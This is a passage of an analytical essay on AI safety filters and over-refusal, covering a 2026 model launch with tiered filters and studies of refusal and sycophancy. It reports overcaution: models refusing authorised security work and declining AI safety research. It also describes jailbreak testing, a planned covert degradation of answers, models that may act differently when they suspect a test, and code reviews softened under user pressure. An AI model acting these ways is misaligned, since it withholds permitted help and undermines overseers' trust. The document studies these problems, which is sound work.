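Developers can't know p for each request, so they use safety filters to estimate which requests are dangerous. Suppose a model receives a million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
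| Answered | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

The filter wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate requests, but about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Legitimate requests are so common that even 1% of them far outnumber the malicious ones.

The filter could still be worth having. It blocks 95 harmful answers and 9,999 useful ones, so it breaks even when a harmful answer does about 105 times as much harm as a useful one does good. At a ratio of 99 it does slightly more harm than good, and at 1,000 it is clearly worthwhile. If blocked users get a substitute that keeps 80% of the benefit, the break-even ratio falls to about 21.

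A more precise filter helps. If it flagged 0.15% of legitimate requests instead of 1% and still caught 95% of the malicious ones, the break-even ratio would fall to about 16, although about 94% of the blocked requests would still be legitimate.

All of this depends on how common misuse is. If 1 request in 100 were malicious, the original filter would block roughly as many malicious requests as legitimate ones. Filters on the most dangerous topics may be closer to that case than filters on everyday programming are.

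### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made this trade-off openly on June 9, 2026, when it released one model in two versions. Only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had extra safety filters and was open to everyone. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor.

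When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the app tells the user about the switch. Programmers who connect their own software to the newer model get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer instead.

Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately made them cautious, accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and prioritized a quick and safe release over precision.

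The 5% figure includes blocks that Anthropic intended, so it isn't a rate of mistakes. It is also a poor measure of the effect on any one profession. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the filters stopped all of it, 97% of sessions would be unaffected, but security researchers could not use the model for their main work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general intelligence index, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

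On June 12 Anthropic suspended both versions after the US government issued an export control directive. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the jailbreak that led to the directive. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.

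After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cybersecurity filters to recognise. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In penetration testing, a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
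| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

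The blocks in the lower two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the filters stop some work that the company would prefer to allow. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The frank review of open_safe probably belongs in one of these two rows, since other models can easily find the hole.

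Anthropic counts a block as a false positive when the filter "is not intended to block" that use. Authorised penetration testing is legitimate in the ordinary sense, but the filter is meant to block it, so doing so doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic could therefore cut its false positives to zero and still withhold a good deal of legitimate critique.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

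Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, for requests about developing leading AI models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up competitors who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Fable would answer these requests itself instead of Opus taking over, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The first version of the system card stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

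According to the card, Anthropic could modify the user's prompt, add steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which adjusts a small number of the model's weights). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

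AI researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a researcher who builds AI models found the visible filters frustrating but accepted that they were consistent and within Anthropic's rights. However, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without warning "categorically misaligned AI", and said he could no longer trust it in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not used an ordinary filter. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball also criticised the decision to degrade answers without notice.

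Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. According to the June 11 changelog entry in the *System Card*, requests of this kind now fall back to an Opus model, as with the other filters, and Anthropic's apps show users which model answered. The revised card describes the filter as narrowly targeting work such as building pre-training pipelines, large training systems and AI chips. It should not affect most AI research, and a request to review the deception experiment would probably not trigger it.

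The original safeguard resembles softened critique more than any other part of the Fable 5 story. An engineer who asked what was wrong with a training pipeline could have received a weaker review and taken it for the model's best work. But the cause would have been a deliberate intervention by the developer, not raters' preference for gentle answers.

### Why biology had broader filters

The biology filter at launch was much broader than the cybersecurity filter was meant to be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

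Anthropic argues that honest and dangerous biology often look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure. Sophisticated attackers can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a plausible explanation from the user doesn't lower p very much. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

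Tests in the *System Card* give some support for a high value of H. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave its users a significant advantage. The resulting plans were plausible on paper, but they relied on untested physics and ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve.

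The company concluded that the model falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve their chances. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

These small exercises ended with written plans, and they measured how much a malicious team could gain, not how many such teams are asking. They strongly support filtering help with weapons development, but they don't justify blocking a patient who wants to understand a blood test. Anthropic defended that kind of blocking only as a temporary downside of releasing the model early.

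Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules for what it should block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining it on new examples. In the company's tests, the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should now get Fable's own answers to many more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology, and to more clinical questions from health professionals.

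Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A virologist who wants a sharp critique of an experiment gets it from the weaker model, even if the experiment is harmless.

### Later versions

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The model's *System Card* (2026) says its cybersecurity filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. It left the biology filters unchanged.

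The most important change for code review is that Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filters still block searches for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. A programmer can therefore ask Fable 5.1 to find the vulnerability in open_safe, though the filter may still block the request by mistake.

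To check the effect on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations with two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. This is useful evidence of improvement, although Anthropic itself decided what counted as defensive.

Filtering continued with Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that the safeguards send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. In most of the company's apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The page refers teams whose legitimate work suffers to the company's verification programmes.

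### A blocked answer is not a trained habit

In Fable 5.1, a small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations and flags traffic that seems related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This can stop an answer without making the underlying model more cautious.

This is easy to see in the two versions of the model, because their weights are identical. In one test in the *System Card* for 5.1, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. With the filters off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic didn't report separate results for Fable 5.1, because the filters fired so consistently on such tests that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

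Fable's blocks are therefore not evidence that reward suppresses critique. The Mythos result is slight evidence against that view, since Mythos had been through Anthropic's full training and still wrote the exploits. But an exploit test is very different from an everyday code review, and it can't show whether the model would tell a proud programmer that their code is unsafe.

Researchers who measure critique have to distinguish between the two causes. If they test Fable through its programming interface and count every refusal, they may attribute the filter's decisions to the model. If they turn on the automatic fallback, some of the reviews they grade will come from Opus. The interface reports both events, so researchers can separate them if they record which model answered. They would need tests without the filters to find out whether models also learn to refuse such requests themselves.

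### Attackers have other tools

Security professionals can reply that filters mainly restrict honest people. An attacker can switch to an unrestricted model, perhaps one running on their own computer, while a defender who follows the rules has to accept a weaker answer.

In the earlier rule, H should include only the harm that an answer adds to what the attacker could do anyway. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, but other tools already make 90% of that harm possible, the added harm is 9.9 times the benefit and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. If other tools already make all of the harm possible, blocking the answer prevents none of it.

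Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains beyond what the tools available at the time provide. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same discovery would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

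The company also agrees with the long-held view in the security community that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. The company thinks that if many widely available models can find a flaw, Fable should be allowed to find and fix it too. This supports the decision to open up source-code review in Fable 5.1.

The objection that attackers can get the same critique elsewhere is weaker for flaws that only the strongest model can find. This holds only until other models can find them too, so a filter that is reasonable when introduced may block useful work for no good reason a year later.

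Some attackers may also get past the filters. Before the launch, testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work as if the safeguards weren't there. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

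The filter is harder to justify when attackers evade it. If it caught only half of the 100 malicious requests in the earlier example and still blocked 9,999 legitimate ones, the harm from a malicious request would have to be about 200 times the benefit of a legitimate one for the filter to break even. The attackers who evade it may also be the most skilled, and if they do the most damage, the required ratio would be even higher.

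### Verified access

A developer that knows who is asking can be less cautious. Suppose 5% of the anonymous people who ask for a working exploit are malicious, compared with 0.1% of those whose identity and job the developer has checked. If answering a malicious person does 99 times as much harm as answering a legitimate one does good, answering a group is worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of its members are malicious. The developer should therefore refuse the anonymous group and answer the verified one.

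Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind that applies to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The company expanded the scheme from one level to three in October.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real |
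| Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and companies' own attack-testing teams, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other offensive tools |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |

Individuals apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

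Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious intent. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team decisions.

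Programmers don't need to join to do ordinary code review, repair known flaws or sort security alerts. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, so customers can get the stronger model's critique without direct access to the model.

Anthropic says a separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals versions of the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. A virologist whose experiment Fable would pass to a weaker model can apply to the program for a better review.

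OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Context (2026), a website that covers AI, describes both companies' cybersecurity schemes as the same template, in which users must verify their identity to get the stronger capabilities. It describes this as an emerging industry default, in which people must be admitted before they can use the best security tools.

Verification reduces the loss for people who can prove what they do, but it favours established organisations. A smaller testing firm without accreditation can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. An independent researcher can get help confirming that a flaw is real but, even with a strong record, can't apply for the tier that covers developing exploits.

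## Do models refuse critique because it resembles harm?

If a model has learned to avoid anything resembling help with an attack, it should refuse honest requests more often when they share words or ideas with malicious ones, even without a filter. Chat models from 2024 often did this, though the reason is harder to establish. Some newer models refuse far less.

### General tests of over-refusal

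XSTest, the first dedicated test of over-refusal, contains 250 hand-written prompts that are safe but superficially resemble unsafe ones, like the question about killing a Linux process. OR-Bench, from 2024, extends the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Either a penalty on apparent harm or supervised fine-tuning on many example refusals would produce that pattern.

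Jordan (2026) ran these and other tests on six models in August 2026 for a different study, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Each model received each prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 difficult prompts from OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer test with 1,187 prompts.

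| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to separate these models, but they still refuse many prompts on the harder tests. Jordan's table excludes prompts that a filter blocked, which were another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard for Opus 5. Including them would bring Opus 5's score to 23.6%, and filter blocks would account for nearly three quarters of that.

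Opus 5 still refused 80.8% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test, and the filter stopped another 16.3%, for a total of 97.1%. Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8%, with no requests blocked by a filter. Opus 5 gets about the same protection while refusing far fewer harmless prompts, but some of the caution may have moved from the model into the filter.

Jordan also had two AI models sort the refused prompts by what a full answer would provide: something usable, such as a script, a procedure or an analysis of weaknesses, or only an explanation or opinion. Where the two models agreed, 91.7% of the refused prompts asked for something usable.

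Jordan then took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request of this kind and had the request rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered the rewritten request every time in 263 of these cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance. A sensitive topic alone therefore doesn't explain most of these refusals. This matters for critique because an analysis of weaknesses counts as usable. A model might readily explain why comparing file paths as text is unsafe, yet hesitate to list the paths that defeat open_safe.

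### Students defending a network

The most direct evidence on security work is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI. The researchers analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The researchers treated every request as legitimate because the competition authorises the work.

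The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also varied a lot with the wording and the task.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Containing an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Containing no such word | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |
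| System hardening (making a configuration safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Vulnerability assessment is closest to the review of open_safe, and the models refused more than a fifth of those requests. But all these rates are uncertain because the researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including "I'm unable to", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A frank review that said "this path could be used for reading files outside /safedir" would have counted as a refusal, and so would a chat model's honest statement that it was unable to log in to a student's server.

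Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The phrase search marked 50% of them as refusals, the researchers marked 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. These figures imply that about 65 of the 100 answers the search flagged were real refusals, along with about 5 of the 100 it did not flag.

Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds, but if the same error rates held for all 2,390 answers, the false alarms and missed refusals would roughly cancel out, leaving the total near 12%. The bigger problem is that the errors may be uneven across tasks. An answer about malware is more likely to contain "potentially malicious" than an answer about log files, so the search may have exaggerated the differences between tasks.

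This kind of search can also miscount refusals by newer models. Jordan found that a search for typical opening phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, finding 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%.

The comparison by vocabulary has another weakness. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without attack words as "semantically equivalent", but they compared all the requests that contained such a word with all those that didn't, not two versions of the same request. Students who write "payload" may be asking for riskier things. One student, for example, wanted an attack tool that would scan every web application on the network and try default passwords every five seconds, though that may be good practice for a competition.

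### When stating authorisation backfires

The models refused nearly twice as often when told that the work was authorised. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce this difference even if the statement itself had no effect.

To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite requests to remove the authorisation while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because it compares versions of the same request, and it suggests that stating the authorisation caused some of the refusals. But the rewriting could also change other details. The request for the password tool originally mentioned a "competition try-out" and training "cyber athletes", while the new version mentioned a "challenge" and improving "our skills". If the researchers reran only requests that a model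 had already refused, the model would also have answered some of them on a second try by chance.

The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both an attack word and a statement of authorisation. The published percentages imply only about ten such requests, so this rate is unreliable.

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a similar effect in a small experiment. Models were given the harmless task of turning a harmful question and its context into a safe paraphrase. The experimenter used the same 100 items with and without the phrase "for AI safety research". Adding the phrase increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave degraded or partial answers.

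A model that responds to stated purposes in this way may have learned something true about its users. Suppose 1% of people who ask for security help are malicious. Half of them claim to be authorised, compared with 6% of honest users, which is roughly the share among the competition's requests. Among people who make the claim, the malicious share is then:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.06) ≈ 7.8%

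Someone who makes the claim is nearly eight times as likely to be malicious, but more than nine in ten people who make it are honest. Nobody at the competition was malicious, so the same habit could only do harm there.

A stated purpose can also lead models to carry out harmful requests. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) wrote two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

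Linder and colleagues therefore recommend judging the technical content instead of the user's story. On their scale, scanning a private Python codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally to an attack, and writing an exploit for what the scan finds contributes meaningfully. A model that followed this scale would have little reason to refuse to review open_safe, whoever asked.

### Why keywords predicted so little

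Requests with attack words drew nearly three times as many refusals as those without, but the words poorly predicted which requests a model would refuse. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used only whether a request contained attack words or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572.

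The reason is that few requests contained the words. The researchers searched for only 11 of them, and the published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests (5%) contained at least one. The models refused about 36 of these and about 255 of the rest, so roughly seven in eight refusals involved none of the 11 words. A classifier that checks only for those words cannot detect these refusals.

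A classifier that used embeddings scored 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. "Which paths would get past this check?" contains none of the 11 words, but its embedding should be close to that of "How do I bypass this check?" Campbell and colleagues give the example of a defender who asks how a piece of malware stays on a machine (its persistence mechanism). This question is close in meaning to a request for help writing malware.

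Refused requests also clustered. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered request. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to avoid requests close in meaning to harmful content.

That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. An embedding also captures the topic and the kind of task, and the researchers didn't measure how close the refused requests were to harmful ones. They leave open what the boundary represents. Requests to log in to a server or change its settings would also cluster, and a chat model without access would be "unable to" carry them out. This might help explain why system hardening had the highest refusal rate, even though requests to lock down a configuration don't sound much like an attack.

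### Security and biology requests in 2026

Refusals of security work show no steady trend across newer models. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Code, and found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A stronger penalty on apparent harm would have this effect. Anthropic reports that the larger Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on the company's general tests.

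Weidener and colleagues ran the kind of matched comparison that the competition study lacks. In May 2026 they gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described the same task but had different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about harmless proteins and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while 13 models refused 6% or less.

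Refusal rates depended on the task as well as the target. The four Claude models together refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. As in Jordan's study, requests for something usable were refused more often.

However, these results mix the model's own refusals with those of filters, and Weidener and colleagues think the uniform wording of Claude's refusals points to a filter. Filters can be very sensitive to wording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), an apparent filter stopped Opus 5.5 on 89% of attempts at one task when one of two options came first, and on 1% when the other did. High refusal rates in biology are therefore weak evidence about what preference training does to a model.

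### Models that declined safety research

Refusals of AI safety research look quite different. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no clear sabotage, but two of the four models often openly declined to help.

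The researchers used Petri, an open tool in which one AI model plays the users and the computer system around the model under test. They adapted it to imitate a version of Claude Code running inside Anthropic. Each scenario combined a goal with a method. Some goals concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to mistakenly report people to the authorities, and others were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics. The methods included writing training data, choosing monitors for a model's traffic and summarising experimental results.

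Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety tasks, while GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 rarely did. The goal had the largest effect on refusals, which were far less common when the goal was ordinary. Whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model had no overall effect, so self-protection doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

Some models objected to the goal because self-preservation can be valid or because a model should be able to report wrongdoing. Others objected to an AI system helping to train itself without proper human approval. The models also called some tasks too broad, and sometimes offered recommendations but declined to make the changes themselves.

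Some of these objections are sensible. Many safety researchers would want an assistant to ask for human approval before altering its own training data. But the models also objected to research meant to make AI systems easier to control.

The comparison between models is somewhat unfair. Souly and colleagues chose the safety goals after seeing how early versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 reacted to such topics, so the scenarios were especially likely to provoke reactions from those two. The model playing the user also sometimes made an innocent task look worse. For example, it turned a mathematics project into a plan to have models solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, which the tested models sometimes refused to help with.

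Two refusals happened during the institute's real work. In the first, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the study's scenarios. The model declined, saying it did not want to assist research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. In the second, a researcher wanted Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models under test would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models and damaging the integrity of tests. It agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the explanation.

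These incidents were rare and neither involved a request for critique, but they show that mentioning deception could interfere with routine research help. The invented experiment on honest dialogues is also about deception, so a model that reacts this way might decline to review it, even though a good review would only make the research more reliable.

Some of the refusals were not very firm. The Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly less often when it had time to reason before answering, and it sometimes wrote that it was overthinking the implications. When the models worked without a user and received automatic messages to continue, they sometimes reconsidered after two or three messages and did the task.

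### The April 2026 follow-up

The institute had shared early results in November 2025. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models and found that by April 2026 refusal rates had fallen close to zero in Anthropic's newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview. The test suite now had 297 scenarios, according to UK AISI's blog post of the same name, and the models carried out whole tasks without a user.

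The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the institute had also expanded and changed the test. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and Opus 4.7 Preview raised the possibility of a test unusually often without prompting. A model that suspects a test might cooperate more than it otherwise would. Kirk and colleagues also report that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task, which a count of refusals would miss.

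The result also shows that a model's refusal rate in one field is a poor guide to its rate in another. The preview of Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused safety research in April, but in May Opus 4.7 refused three quarters of Weidener and colleagues' harmless protein requests.

### Resemblance, suspicion or a view about research

Resemblance to harmful text explains the security results fairly well. Models refused more often when requests contained attack words, and the refused requests were close in meaning, although measuring the strength of the effect would require better detection and matched requests. Resemblance explains the refusals of safety research less well. A plan to stop a model from wrongly reporting its users has little in common with a request for malware, and models that refused such plans were far more willing to use the same methods to improve mathematics.

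Suspicion of the user is consistent with the finding that statements of authorisation can backfire, but it seems to have played a smaller part in the institute's scenarios. The Opus 4.5 preview was occasionally unsure whether someone was trying to manipulate it, but rarely certain, and it seldom challenged the user. The explanatory file that persuaded Sonnet 4.5 also shows that a justification can help, at least when it gives reasons for the work instead of only stating who the user is.

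A learned view about which research is proper best explains the safety refusals. The models objected to particular goals, and changing the goal changed their behaviour. General caution doesn't explain the refusals, because Sonnet 4.5 often refused safety research and Opus 4.1 seldom did, even though Sonnet 4.5 was the least cautious of the three Claude models by Anthropic's own measure. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of harmless requests about sensitive topics, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5.

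*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that the purpose of research also affects whether models refuse. In its Distress Rig setting, Claude refused 15–17% of the time when the user gave no purpose or said the work might inform research, and 51% of the time when the user said it was not for research. Kimi's refusal rate rose from 13–18% to 55% across the same conditions. Claude often assumed without being told that the user was doing research, which would explain why saying so made little difference.

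The same researchers chose two settings where a refusal would seriously hinder safety research, one of which involved models that cheat to earn reward. Claude did not refuse in either setting, and Kimi refused less than 1% of the time. These results support the institute's finding that newer models rarely refuse valuable safety work.

A model's stated reasons are only indirect evidence of why it refused. A model could refuse because a scenario contains words like "deception" and then produce a principled explanation. To check, researchers could describe the same goal in different words and see whether the refusals continue.

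### What a harmlessness reward would predict

Most directly, a reward for harmlessness should lead models to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, since a reward model that mistakes a legitimate request for a harmful one will favour a refusal. It could also teach models to distrust claims of authorisation. People who test models for weaknesses often invent a good reason for a bad request, and if the training comparisons contain many false claims of authorisation and few true ones, the model learns that refusing after such a claim is rewarded.

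If models refuse critique because it resembles harm, we would expect them to object to safety research only if raters judged that research harmful or the written principles described it that way. Crowdworkers who asked for help with bank robberies are unlikely to have taught a model that self-preservation deserves protection. The model more likely learned this from written principles about an AI's character, feedback from other models, or examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It may also have overgeneralized a reasonable lesson about honesty or human oversight.

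None of these studies compared a model before and after preference training, so they can't show which training stage caused the refusals. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work that found refusals in both SFT and RLHF data, and found that the mix of refusals in that data was strongly related to how the finished models behaved. Yang and colleagues' argument about sycophancy could therefore apply to refusals too.

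Anthropic's models went from frequently refusing safety research to almost never refusing it within about six months, and Opus 5 later combined low over-refusal with strong protection against harmful requests, partly by using a filter. Training a model to be harmless therefore doesn't have to make it frequently refuse legitimate research. This suggests that developers can correct the problem once they measure it, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did so by changing the reward. Different SFT examples or clearer principles could have produced the same result.

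## Are critiques softer when the model does not refuse?

A softened review doesn't count as a refusal, so to measure softening, researchers have to know which faults the work contains and count how many the review reports. They also have to vary something that might make the model lenient, such as the user's opinion of the work.

### When the user vouches for the code

Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, tested what happens when a user says the code is clean. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to find code smells, which are design weaknesses that make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The four smells included overly long methods and "feature envy", where a method relies too heavily on another class.

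Each request contained one piece of code and the definition of one smell, and the model had to rate the smell's severity from "none" to "critical". In the neutral version, the user only asked for an analysis. In the other versions, the user was "100% confident" that the code was clean, said that it followed well-known design principles, or said that a static analysis tool (a program that checks code without running it) had found nothing.

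When the user vouched for the code, the models changed 38–73% of their answers. The claim about the tool usually worsened their answers the most. With that claim, both models missed every case of feature envy, and Qwen also missed every overly long method.

Fahad and colleagues also report that the models went along with the misleading prompts up to 100% of the time, but this overstates how many real faults the models failed to report. Qwen's percentages match counts out of 175, the number of samples for each smell, and most of the samples were clean. For feature envy, Qwen answered "none" for all 175 samples whenever the user vouched for the code. Its neutral answers differed for 127 of them, so it must have flagged those 127 when asked neutrally. The whole dataset has only 42 real cases of feature envy, so at least 85 of the flags Qwen dropped under pressure were false alarms, though it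 dropped every correct one too.

The vouching prompts also told or asked the model to answer "none". A model could comply because it follows instructions, without deferring to the user's opinion. A fairer test would state the opinion without requesting a particular answer.

The researchers tried to fix this with a longer prompt. It labelled the user's comment as an unverified claim, had the model work through a checklist of evidence, and tied the severity rating to the number of signs found. With this prompt, the models changed 12–46% of their answers and found 35–63% of the real smells, depending on the model and the smell. The checklist also gives the model signs to look for, which may account for part of the improvement. The prompt didn't help in every case. Llama found 56% of the overly long methods with it, and had found 58% without it when the user said the code followed design principles.

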